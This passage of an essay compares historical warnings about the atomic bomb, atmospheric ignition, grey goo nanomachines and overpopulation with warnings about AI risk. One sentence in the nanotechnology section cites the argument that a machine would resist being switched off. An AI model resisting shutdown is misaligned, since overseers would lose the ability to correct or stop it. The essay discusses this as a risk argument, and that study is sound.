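Szilard had proposed a secrecy agreement among physicists as early as 1935. In 1939 he, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf tried to arrange one. Authors would send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would hold them back from print. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted a majority decision to withhold the Columbia papers. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, and even Niels Bohr, who doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, went along with it.

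Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not agree to withhold its results. They had already published their discovery of neutrons from fission, believed in open science and feared that others would overtake them. They had also read in an American press release that a group in Washington had found the same neutrons, and concluded that the secret was out. In fact, the Washington neutrons came from a harmless side effect. In April the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart reports that this paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

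A second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940, with German troops overrunning France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. By then Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor, and had reluctantly kept the result to himself. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. The physicists acted without any government's help, but only after the war had made the danger obvious to almost everyone.

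### Warning and building

By the summer of 1939 Szilard was both warning about the bomb and trying to get somebody to build it. He and Wigner first went to Albert Einstein for help in stopping Belgium from selling Congo uranium to Germany. The plan grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Progress was slow at first. The first official committee promised $6,000, and nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the following spring.

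Szilard explained that he and his colleagues wanted the bomb mainly because they feared Germany would get it first. He said only a bomb of their own could deter a German one. Their fear was reasonable because fission had been discovered in Berlin and German scientists had stopped publishing on it. But the Americans were mostly racing against an imagined rival, since Germany never came close to building a bomb.

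When Germany was nearly beaten, Szilard asked what the bomb was now for. That spring he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, warning that using the bomb might start an arms race with Russia. Byrnes said General Groves, the head of the project, had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Byrnes also thought the bomb might make the Russians more manageable.

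In June a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilard, advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating it first. In July Szilard wrote a petition against bombing Japanese cities on moral grounds, and more than fifty people on the Chicago project signed it, including all its leading physicists. The Nuclear Museum notes that a later version was milder, asking only that Japan first hear the surrender terms and have a chance to accept them. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, disagreed with Szilard. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

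Szilard had the most influence when the government still needed someone to explain what uranium could do. By 1945 the government had the bomb and could ignore him. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI researchers and company leaders who build the technology they warn about so that somebody worse does not build it first. They may be right about the rival and still lose their say over how people use the technology. But this is only one precedent, from a wartime military project, and Toby Ord (2022) sensibly advises readers to treat the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby land rather than as a map.

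### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Teller raised a more alarming possibility with a small group of physicists at Berkeley. An atomic bomb would be hot enough to make some light nuclei fuse, and most of the air is nitrogen. If fusing nitrogen heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more, the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory.

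The answer depended on whether burning nitrogen would gain heat faster than it lost it. Hot electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the fullest version of the argument is a secret report that Teller and two colleagues wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse very easily, and still found that the air would always lose energy faster than it gained it.

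Accounts differ on how sure the physicists were in 1945. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. AI Impacts calculates that a three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. He told John Horgan in a 1991 interview, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the idea had not even crossed his mind at the test. Bethe is more convincing about the figure, because comparing heat gained with heat lost does not produce a probability. If Compton did give one, it was probably his own judgment of how far he could trust the calculation.

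That worry was reasonable, as Ord and colleagues' formula shows. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and a mistake about helium had misled nuclear physicists only a few years before. In the 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge used a purpose-built accelerator to make the measurements and found fusion even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that nobody had told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

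The insiders took the possibility seriously and got the right answer. But the people who judged the risk were also building the bomb, and the public, who would have died with them if they had been wrong, knew nothing about it.

### The seven questions

1. **Who spoke first?** Wells described the weapon before anyone else in this history, using Soddy's science. An outsider and an insider therefore share the credit.

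2. **Was it a warning?** Wells's novel was at least partly one, though its war leads to a world government. Szilard's was unmistakable. In 1935 he told a professor that his ideas could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first.

3. **Who carried it?** Szilard did, almost alone, for over five years. He resembles Callendar in his persistence, but he joined the field he was warning about and did its experiments himself.

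4. **How did the field answer?** With polite disbelief. Szilard predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

5. **What moved the field?** The discovery of fission, by chemists who were not looking for a weapon, and then the count of neutrons. War persuaded physicists to accept secrecy, which argument alone had not.

6. **What interests did the warners have?** Some British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patent, but he gave it to the Admiralty for nothing. As a refugee he had strong personal reasons to fear Germany, which may have made him overestimate its bomb. They cannot explain why he opposed using the American one.

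7. **How did it turn out?** Events vindicated Szilard about the chain reaction by 1942 and about the arms race by 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own. Wells's war, in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities of the world, has not happened. Deterrence, treaties and luck may all have helped to prevent it, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

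## Self-replicating nanomachines

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a chain reaction in which machines too small to see would build copies of themselves out of ordinary matter. Unlike Szilard's, it might need neither uranium nor a government. Drexler's warning began much as the one about AI did. An eminent scientist came up with the idea, and a circle of enthusiasts outside the relevant field worked out the dangers. But nobody has built the machines, and few people now worry about them.

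### From Feynman to grey goo

The physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner talk to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959, the same month as Wiener's lecture on machines and their purposes. The talk, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), invited physicists into the new field of controlling matter on a very small scale. Drexler later described Feynman's vision as factories that build smaller factories, until molecular machines make products exact to the last atom. According to Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* (2010), one listener remembered fearing that Feynman meant there were plenty of lousy jobs in physics. Feynman's name later made the idea more respectable, but it lends no support to the fears, because he was inviting people to build things rather than warning them.

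Drexler started from biology. Every cell contains ribosomes, machines that make proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* calls biology an irrefutable proof that complex systems can be built from individually placed molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers", devices that would place reactive molecules precisely and so build almost anything, including more assemblers. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, he expected them within 30 years and hoped they would bring clean industry, very long lives and the settlement of the solar system.

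One chapter, "Engines of Destruction", warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. People who followed the subject called this "grey goo".

Self-replicating machines would multiply exponentially, like the neutrons in Szilard's chain reaction. A machine that weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, would have over a trillion tonnes of descendants after 100 doublings, which is roughly the dry weight of all living things. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a more technical book, Drexler proposed that molecular factories could double their own stock in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, 100 doublings would take less than 12 days.

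*E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in a laboratory flask, but it has not overrun the Earth, because it runs out of food and other organisms eat it. To overrun the Earth, a grey goo machine would have to copy itself quickly, find energy and raw material almost everywhere, and survive outdoors.

### Bill Joy's alarm

For the next 14 years the idea circulated mainly among Drexler's readers, on the Extropians mailing list and at the Foresight Institute, which he had founded with Christine Peterson. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, then made it famous in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share the danger that one could copy itself into many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He added that they would need no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge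 could cause a catastrophe.

Joy enjoyed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and raised its ethical problems at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic components made of single molecules were now practical. Joy reread the book and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. That conclusion went well beyond Hasslacher's news, since such components can't build anything, including copies of themselves.

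Joy proposed giving up research that was too dangerous. Markoff (2000) reported his essay as a break with an industry that was usually optimistic about itself. A post on the Extropians' list, *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, noted that much of the essay matched what Drexler had written. It predicted that many members would disagree with Joy because he thought the end of humanity could and should be prevented.

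### Smalley against Drexler

The chemist Richard Smalley shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later said it had started his own journey in nanotechnology, but by 2001 he was the book's best-known critic. In his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he considered how soon Drexler's robots would appear and wrote that "the simple answer is never".

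Smalley's first objection was that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat. To put one atom in place, the assembler would also have to control the surrounding atoms that take part in the reaction, so several fingers would have to fit in a space about a billionth of a metre across. His second objection was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger firmly enough to be carried might not come off at the right moment. Finney (2001), in *Re*, passed extracts to the Extropians and remarked that they contained nothing new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

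Drexler answered in an open letter, printed with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He said he had never proposed fingers that manipulate single atoms. His assemblers would bring whole reactive molecules together, and like enzymes and ribosomes they would need no fingers, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another.

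Smalley first replied that a reactive molecule contains several atoms, so controlling it would take even more fingers. His second and better argument was about enzymes and ribosomes, which do precise chemistry but work in water. An assembler that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water, and biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. An assembler that did without water would need a kind of chemistry that people had failed to find for centuries, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

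Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would carry molecules to the right spot in a dry machine. Because molecules would meet only where the designers wanted, they would have few chances to react in the wrong way. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond in solution or from vapour, without living cells.

Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but not the one you want. He argued that the atoms have to move along a particular path, which requires something very like an enzyme to guide them, and therefore a liquid for it to work in. He thought the reactions that would work reliably under mechanical control must form "a very, very short list".

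The reliability of each reaction matters a great deal for a machine that copies itself. Suppose a copy takes a million steps, each goes wrong with probability *e*, and one mistake ruins it. The chance that the copy works is

(1 − *e*)^1,000,000.

If *e* is one in a million, about 37% of copies work. A machine that makes three copies before it wears out leaves an average of 1.1 working successors, so the population grows. If *e* is one in 100,000, only about one copy in 22,000 works, and the machines die out. Designers could increase the share of working copies by correcting errors, as cells do, or by using spare parts, as Drexler intended. Drexler expected the reactions to be as reliable as switching in a computer, whereas Smalley expected most of them to fail.

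Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley also had no good grounds for insisting that the reactions needed a liquid, since manufacturers already grow diamond from hot gas. But he was right to ask for the chemistry, because Drexler offered general principles and referred readers to *Nanosystems* instead of giving the working sequence of reactions a chemist would want to see. The letters therefore did not settle how many reactions would work reliably. Neither man could run an experiment to find out, as Fermi and Szilard had, because nobody in 2003 had an assembler arm.

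At the end of his last letter, Smalley described 30 essays he had read by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of the children assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. If Drexler was wrong, scaring them was a real harm, but it doesn't show who was right about the chemistry.

### The judgments of 2004 and 2006

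The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering held a workshop for their joint study of nanotechnology. Many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The two academies were more careful in their 2004 final report, which said they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or industry.

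Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) points out that the academies' conclusion rested on little work. Their report discussed the subject on only two pages and relied on the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, one paper Drexler had co-written and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. The academies could fairly say that nobody had shown the machines to be possible, but they had not examined Drexler's calculations closely enough to rule the machines out.

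The paper they cited came out that June, and Drexler used it to withdraw part of his own warning. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), which announced the paper, described the alternative as inherently safe. A desktop factory could make products, and even parts for another factory, but it would depend on people for chemicals, power and instructions, so it could not run wild any more than a printer could. Drexler still thought physics allowed runaway replicators, but somebody would have to design one on purpose, whereas Joy had feared a simple laboratory accident.

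Drexler still worried about the technology. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" from other serious concerns. Factories that can make more factories could also make weapons quickly and cheaply, so "inherently safe" is a poor description of them.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reporting at the request of Congress, found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it didn't trust them as a forecast, because nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions such a system might achieve. It recommended funding experiments. This was the fairest of the official judgments, since it recognized that both sides of the dispute lacked experimental evidence.

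### Refuted, abandoned or untested

A warning can fade because someone refutes it, because nobody builds the technology, or because people lose interest before anyone tests it. Drexler's predicted date proved wrong when his 30 years ran out in 2016, and he abandoned the idea that useful manufacturing would bring dangerous replicators. But nobody has refuted the claim that a machine could copy itself in the wild and overwhelm living things.

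In 2015, Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof that the underlying technology was possible or impossible. It had consulted five people, who generally found some form of it plausible in principle. One of them, Adam Marblestone, said that molecular manufacturing appeared compatible with known physics (Open Philanthropy, 2014). He thought grey goo was unlikely to be a risk for at least decades, because it would need both to replicate itself and to use almost any raw material. The panel was not hostile to the idea, since two of the five were Drexler and Phoenix, and the review's author, Nick Beckstead, had worked with Drexler at Oxford. The physicists Philip Moriarty and Richard Jones were more doubtful. Moriarty thought the method would work only for a limited range of materials, and Jones saw no clear way to get from soft, biological machines to Drexler's hard, dry ones.

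Drexler says nobody built an assembler because misconceptions about whether it is possible discouraged a coordinated effort. Jones says the science is difficult, and later developments fit his explanation better. In *The slow road to digital matter*, on Soft Machines, he observes that the nearest things to the nanobots imagined in the 1980s are particles that carry drugs to tumours and messenger RNA into cells, as in two of the Covid vaccines. These particles work by analogy with cell biology. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, was an early believer in Drexler's machines but had stopped expecting them by 2004. In a 2026 update to his online notebook, *Nanotechnology* (1995), he writes that even people whom Drexler inspired ended up doing something much wetter and more chemical.

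How much their absence proves depends on how hard people tried. Suppose that in 1986 there was an even chance that assemblers were feasible. If many well-funded teams had tried, and had a 60% chance of success by now if the thing was feasible, their failure would lower the probability to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

If so few people tried that the chance of success was only 10%, it would fall just to

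(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The truth is probably somewhere between these views. The United States budgeted over $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015, but none of it went to a focused effort on assemblers. People abandoned the project, and its central claim is still untested, though it looks less likely than it did in 1986.

### The seven questions

1. **Who spoke first?** Drexler did, as far as grey goo is concerned. Von Neumann had already described automata that build other automata, but not as a threat to life. In 1986 Drexler was an outsider to chemistry. He later took a doctorate at MIT in molecular nanotechnology, a field he had largely invented, so his later status is harder to decide.

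2. **Was it a warning?** Yes, though it came in a mostly hopeful book. Drexler thought assemblers were inevitable and argued that the danger of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. Szilard had reasoned the same way about the bomb.

3. **Who carried it?** Drexler and the Foresight Institute did, and then Joy, who was an expert in computing but not in chemistry. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) took the idea to a much larger audience.

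4. **How did the field answer?** Mostly by refusing to discuss it. *The future of nanotechnology*, a 2004 article in Physics World, notes that many scientists thought Drexler's tiny robots too absurd to be worth considering. Smalley at least gave reasons.

5. **What moved the field?** Nothing moved it towards the warning. The person who moved was Drexler, and he did so because he had found a design without free-living replicators.

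6. **What interests did the warners have?** Drexler wanted a large research programme, and by 2004 grey goo had become an obstacle to it, so his retreat deserves a little less weight than a concession against his own interest would. Smalley had campaigned for national funding of nanotechnology and did not want a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" to frighten people away from it.

7. **How did it turn out?** Grey goo has not happened, and precautions cannot take the credit. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the Foresight Institute completed safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology in 1999–2000, but nobody had a machine to apply them to.

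### The same circle

Drexler was a research affiliate of MIT's AI laboratory when *Engines of Creation* appeared, and Marvin Minsky wrote its foreword. In the chapter on destruction, Drexler called replicating assemblers and thinking machines "basic threats to people and to life on Earth", so he was also an early voice on AI risk. Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity, reviewed the book for *Technology Review* that October. Joy's essay also covered both dangers. Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030 and feared that his own work might help to replace the species.

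The connection lasted after most people had lost interest in assemblers. Drexler moved to Oxford, where he worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Phoenix co-wrote the chapter on nanotechnology in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* says his more recent research has been on AI risk. Hardly anybody took his place in working on nanotechnology's risks. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile for people choosing a career, cites an estimate that around one full-time person was working on the problem.

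Many in this circle expected a future with both assemblers and superintelligence. They were wrong about how soon assemblers would arrive, which counts somewhat against their judgment of what engineers will build and when. The error is much weaker evidence against Omohundro's chess robot argument, because the claim that a machine would resist being switched off does not depend on chemistry or on a date.

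### When the two warnings came apart

In 2000, an observer would probably have considered nanotechnology a more urgent danger than AI. Ball recalls in *Techno-pipe dreams* that it seemed a bigger threat than AI, which did not seem to be making much progress. Neither warning was based on a working machine, and most experts in both fields were unconcerned.

By 2004 the advocates had begun to differ, with Drexler playing down accidents just after Yudkowsky had become more worried about AI. This reflected the two men's views rather than a difference between the technologies. Even in 2009, an observer could have compared the AAAI panel's scepticism with the Royal Society's and concluded that both fields had sensibly rejected science fiction.

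Someone could probably first have told the warnings about AI and nanomachines apart on good evidence in 2013 or early 2014. By then Russell, an undoubted insider, had begun to warn about AI, whereas Smalley had gone from admiring Drexler to being his chief opponent. Companies also had a strong reason to continue with AI, because it was improving in ways that could earn them billions, while nobody was selling anything that led towards an assembler. By June 2015, Open Philanthropy had reported that Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making molecular manufacturing safe, of the kind that two organisations had already proposed for AI.

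All these signs concern whether engineers would build the machines. An observer in 2013 could reasonably have concluded that advanced AI was much more likely to arrive than assemblers and still have had no idea whether people could control it.

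## Population and famine

Drexler never won over the leading chemists. The warning about overpopulation won much more support among scientists, and in 1992 most of the world's Nobel laureates in the sciences signed a version of it. By then its best-known forecast, that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, had already failed. The laureates' agreement counts for very little if they endorsed that forecast, so the exact wording of what they signed matters.

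### Malthus's two rates

Thomas Malthus, an English curate, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that an unchecked population doubles about every 25 years, as he believed America's had, while food production could at best grow by its original amount in each such period. After 225 years, or nine doublings, there would be 512 times as many people and only 10 times as much food.

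Since a population cannot outgrow its food supply for long, something has to hold its numbers down. Malthus thought late marriage did this in part, and hunger, disease and war did the rest. He believed this pressure had always existed, and he gave no date for a catastrophe. The weak part of his argument was the limit on food, for which he had little evidence. The world's population has grown about eightfold since he wrote, and people on average eat better.

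### Ehrlich's forecast

Paul Ehrlich, an entomologist at Stanford, did give a date. Smithsonian Magazine notes that his colleagues knew him for studying how butterflies and flowering plants evolved together. That makes him a neighbouring expert, because he understood animal populations but had no recognised work on human populations or farming. According to The Conversation, his book sold more than two million copies and went through 20 reprints by 1971.

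In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) explained that modern medicine had cut death rates in poor countries much faster than birth rates had fallen. In Ceylon, for example, the death rate halved within a decade of the first spraying of DDT against malarial mosquitoes in 1946. The world's population was doubling about every 37 years. Food production in poor countries had been falling behind population growth since about 1958, and in 1966 the United States had to ship a quarter of its wheat crop to India. With the American surpluses now gone, Ehrlich saw nothing to fill the gap.

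He opened the book by saying that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He was more careful in later chapters, where he wrote that massive famines would come by the early 1980s if the pessimists were right, and that most of the evidence so far favoured them. He also sketched three scenarios, which he called possibilities, not predictions. In the mildest, perhaps half a billion people starve.

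Ehrlich considered the two developments that might prove him wrong, new varieties of grain and family planning. He thought the new grains were the most promising way to reduce the famines, but nobody knew how well they would resist pests. He wrote that family planning "doesn't work". Here he followed the demographer Kingsley Davis, who had argued that such programmes help couples have the number of children they want, when most couples in poor countries wanted many.

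### Food, deaths and births

The table gives rounded world figures. Estimates of famine deaths can differ by a factor of two or more, but the fall after the 1960s is far too large to be a counting error.

| Decade | Famine deaths | Births per woman, mid-decade | Cereal yield, mid-decade (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | over 15 million | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 1970s | 3–4 million | 4.1 | 1.9 |
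| 1980s | 1–2 million | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 1990s | 1–3 million | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Most of the deaths in the 1960s occurred in China, in a famine that was caused largely by government policy and ended before Ehrlich wrote. The toll of the 1970s was terrible, but a small fraction of what he had forecast.

Ehrlich was nearly right about population, which almost doubled from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 6.5 billion 37 years later. He was wrong about food. One of the experts he quoted, Raymond Ewell, could not see how India would feed another 200 million people by 1980. Another, Louis Bean, gave two-to-one odds that India's grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. The 1970–71 harvest was about 108 million tons. By 1980 India had added nearly as many people as Ewell expected, and although many of them were undernourished, there was no mass starvation.

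Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder, had much to do with this. His team in Mexico bred short wheats that could take heavy doses of fertiliser without falling over. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug reported that Mexico's average wheat yield had risen from 750 to nearly 3,000 kilograms per hectare in 26 years. India, which began growing the Mexican wheats in the mid-1960s, raised its wheat harvest from a then-record 12.3 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

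Ehrlich also relied too much on food per person, which is a poor guide to how many people will starve. The economist Amartya Sen later studied the 1974 famine in Bangladesh and found that the country had more food per person that year than in the years just before and after. Farm labourers had lost wages because of floods while the price of rice rose sharply, so they could not afford the food that was available.

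### The bet with Simon

Julian Simon, an economist who had written on population growth, thought more people would mean more ideas and, in the long run, cheaper resources. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would not become scarcer, and let his opponents choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world gained more than 800 million people over the decade, but the price of the metals fell to about $424, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

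Simon was lucky with the dates of the bet. Metals were expensive in 1980, and a cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economist Katherine Kiel and two colleagues later worked out who would have won in every ten-year period since 1900, and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. So the bet is weak evidence for Simon's general view, and even weaker evidence about famine, because it was on the prices of metals rather than food. A bet on wheat would have been more relevant, though Simon would have won that too, since wheat also became cheaper over the decade.

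### What the scientists signed

The physicist Henry Kendall wrote the most famous of the scientists' appeals, *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Kendall, 1992), for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group. He wrote that people and the natural world were on a collision course, and that no more than "one or a few decades" remained to change it. About 1,700 scientists signed the appeal. It covers the ozone layer, water, fisheries, soil, forests and species as well as population, but does not forecast how many people would starve or when.

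The academies were just as careful in the statement that representatives of 58 of them endorsed after a meeting in New Delhi in October 1993. The short version reproduced by IAP (1994), the academies' international network, calls for zero population growth "within the lifetime of our children". The signatories observed that food production had lagged behind population over the previous decade, but they did not predict mass famine. In the full text, published by National Academies Press, they judged that continued population growth "poses a great risk to humanity" and that it would be imprudent to rely on science and technology alone.

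Both groups also disagreed with Ehrlich about the remedy. He had called for compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Kendall's signatories asked for voluntary family planning, and the academies wanted to eliminate coercive practices.

The agreement had limits. The African Academy of Sciences helped to organise the New Delhi meeting but is not among the signatories, though the academies of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda are. Down To Earth's *Not merely a numbers game* reports that the African delegation issued its own statement, in which it treated people as a resource for development and not simply as consumers. Nathan Keyfitz, a leading demographer, and Kerstin Kiessling of the Royal Swedish Academy put more of the blame on consumption in rich countries. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that poor rural families need their children's labour, so handing out contraceptives would not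 be enough.

The scientists who signed Kendall's text agreed on a broad concern that was hard to dispute and hard to test, much like the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. They did not endorse the famine that Ehrlich predicted, which never came, and their agreement does not vindicate him. The numbers in Kendall's text have not held up well. It cited a World Bank estimate that the population would not level off below 12.4 billion, whereas the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion. Most of the laureates who signed had no special knowledge of crops or birth rates and had to take such figures from others.

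*Tackle rising population, consumption* (2012) reports that 105 academies named population growth and unsustainable consumption as two of the world's greatest challenges. In 2017, 15,364 scientists signed *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017), about nine times as many as had signed Kendall's warning. These signatures are reasonable evidence that scientists were worried about the environment, but they don't support the case for the famine Ehrlich predicted, which by then was more than thirty years overdue.

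### An averted disaster or a mistaken forecast

A warning that leads to successful precautions can look foolish afterwards, and Ehrlich's defenders may fairly say that new crops and smaller families prevented the harm he warned of. Borlaug never thought he had refuted the pessimists. He said in his Nobel lecture that the new crops had given humanity a "breathing space", and in *Acceptance Speech* (Borlaug, 1970) that there could be no permanent progress against hunger until the people working on food and those working on population control worked together.

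The ozone layer, which Kendall also listed, is a case with good evidence that a disaster was averted. Chemists worked out how chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans destroys ozone, and found the ozone thinning over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. Scientists then measured chlorine levels as they stopped rising and began to fall, and could calculate how much ozone the world would otherwise have lost.

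The case for an averted famine is much weaker. Ehrlich said that people would starve whatever anyone did, so his forecast was wrong even if a crash programme saved them. His book also did not prompt the work on better wheat, since Borlaug's programme began in 1944 and the seed reached India before the book came out. Older worries about population may have helped to attract funding for that work.

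India grew 7.7 million tons more wheat in 1970 than in 1965, enough to feed roughly 38 million people at 200 kilograms of grain per person per year. By Ehrlich's figures, India's population was growing by 14 to 18 million a year, or 70 to 90 million over the five years, so the extra wheat could feed about half of the added population. Without it, India would have needed more imports or gone hungrier, and a bad monsoon might have killed a great many people. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin later estimated that without the new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have had about 13–14% fewer calories by 2000. That would have been a serious loss, but far less severe than half a billion deaths in the 1970s.

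Family planning could have done very little to prevent a famine in the 1970s, because most of the people who needed feeding then were already alive in 1968. It matters more for the decades since. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that Ehrlich came to attribute the fall in births to women's education and jobs, the cost of large families and better access to contraception. He had underestimated how quickly people could come to want smaller families.

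The new crops did avert some harm, but the forecast was mistaken. Ehrlich thought a mistake would not matter much. In his last chapter he compared his position to Pascal's wager, in which a person who believes in God loses nothing if there is none. If he was wrong, he wrote, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier". That is true of better seed and voluntary contraception. But in his mildest scenario, which he found the most appealing, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt because it considers them beyond hope. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that Ehrlich also wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for a campaign of compulsory sterilisation in India. India's government sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under duress. It had its own reasons, but the episode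 shows that acting on a false alarm can do great harm.

### The seven questions

1. **Who spoke first?** The Chinese scholar Hong Liangji made a similar argument in 1793, five years before Malthus. Malthus had no standing in the subject when he wrote, though he later became a professor of political economy.

2. **Was it a warning?** Malthus wrote mainly to refute people who believed that society could be perfected. Ehrlich was plainly warning, and wanted immediate action.

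3. **Who carried it?** Businessmen and conservationists did, as well as scientists. The phrase "population bomb" comes from a 1954 pamphlet issued by a fund set up by Hugh Moore, who had made his money from paper cups. The head of the Sierra Club, a conservation group, wrote the foreword to Ehrlich's book.

4. **How did the field answer?** The specialists were divided. Among demographers, Davis shared Ehrlich's doubts about family planning, while Donald Bogue predicted in 1967 that population growth would be close to zero by 2000, which was also wrong. The population committee of the US National Academy of Sciences thought zero growth might be essential eventually but had little support as a current goal. Ehrlich complained that the committee did not include one competent ecologist. Among agricultural economists, Bean was gloomy, but Lester Brown hoped the new grains would transform farming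 in Asia, and Ester Boserup had argued in 1965 that growing populations learn to farm more intensively.

5. **What moved the field?** Good harvests and falling birth rates did. By the 1990s, specialists were talking less about targets for population and more about women's education and health.

6. **What interests did the warners have?** Ehrlich became a celebrity, but he had a secure post and a good reputation already. He suspected members of the academy's committee of defending family planning because they had worked in it.

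7. **How did it turn out?** The famine forecast failed, and events have not vindicated Malthus's fixed limit on food. Demsas goes too far in saying that Ehrlich was wrong about everything, however. In the same book he worried about lead from petrol, three years after Clair Patterson's paper, and about carbon dioxide in the air.

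## Which past warning AI most resembles

AI's history follows much the same order of events as global warming's, and the people building AI have behaved rather like the people who built the atomic bomb. Until about 2013, though, the warning about AI looked a lot like the one about nanomachines. All three comparisons have weaknesses.

| Question | AI | Global warming | Chain reaction | Nanomachines | Population and famine |
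|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke first? | Turing, an insider, then Wiener and Good, neighbouring experts | Foote, an amateur, on the gas; Högbom and Arrhenius, insiders, on coal | Wells, an outsider, using Soddy's science | Drexler, an outsider | Hong and Malthus, outsiders |
| Was it a warning? | Only just in 1951; clearly by 1960 | Not for sixty years | Partly in Wells, plainly in Szilard | Yes, in a hopeful book | Not mainly in Malthus; plainly in Ehrlich |
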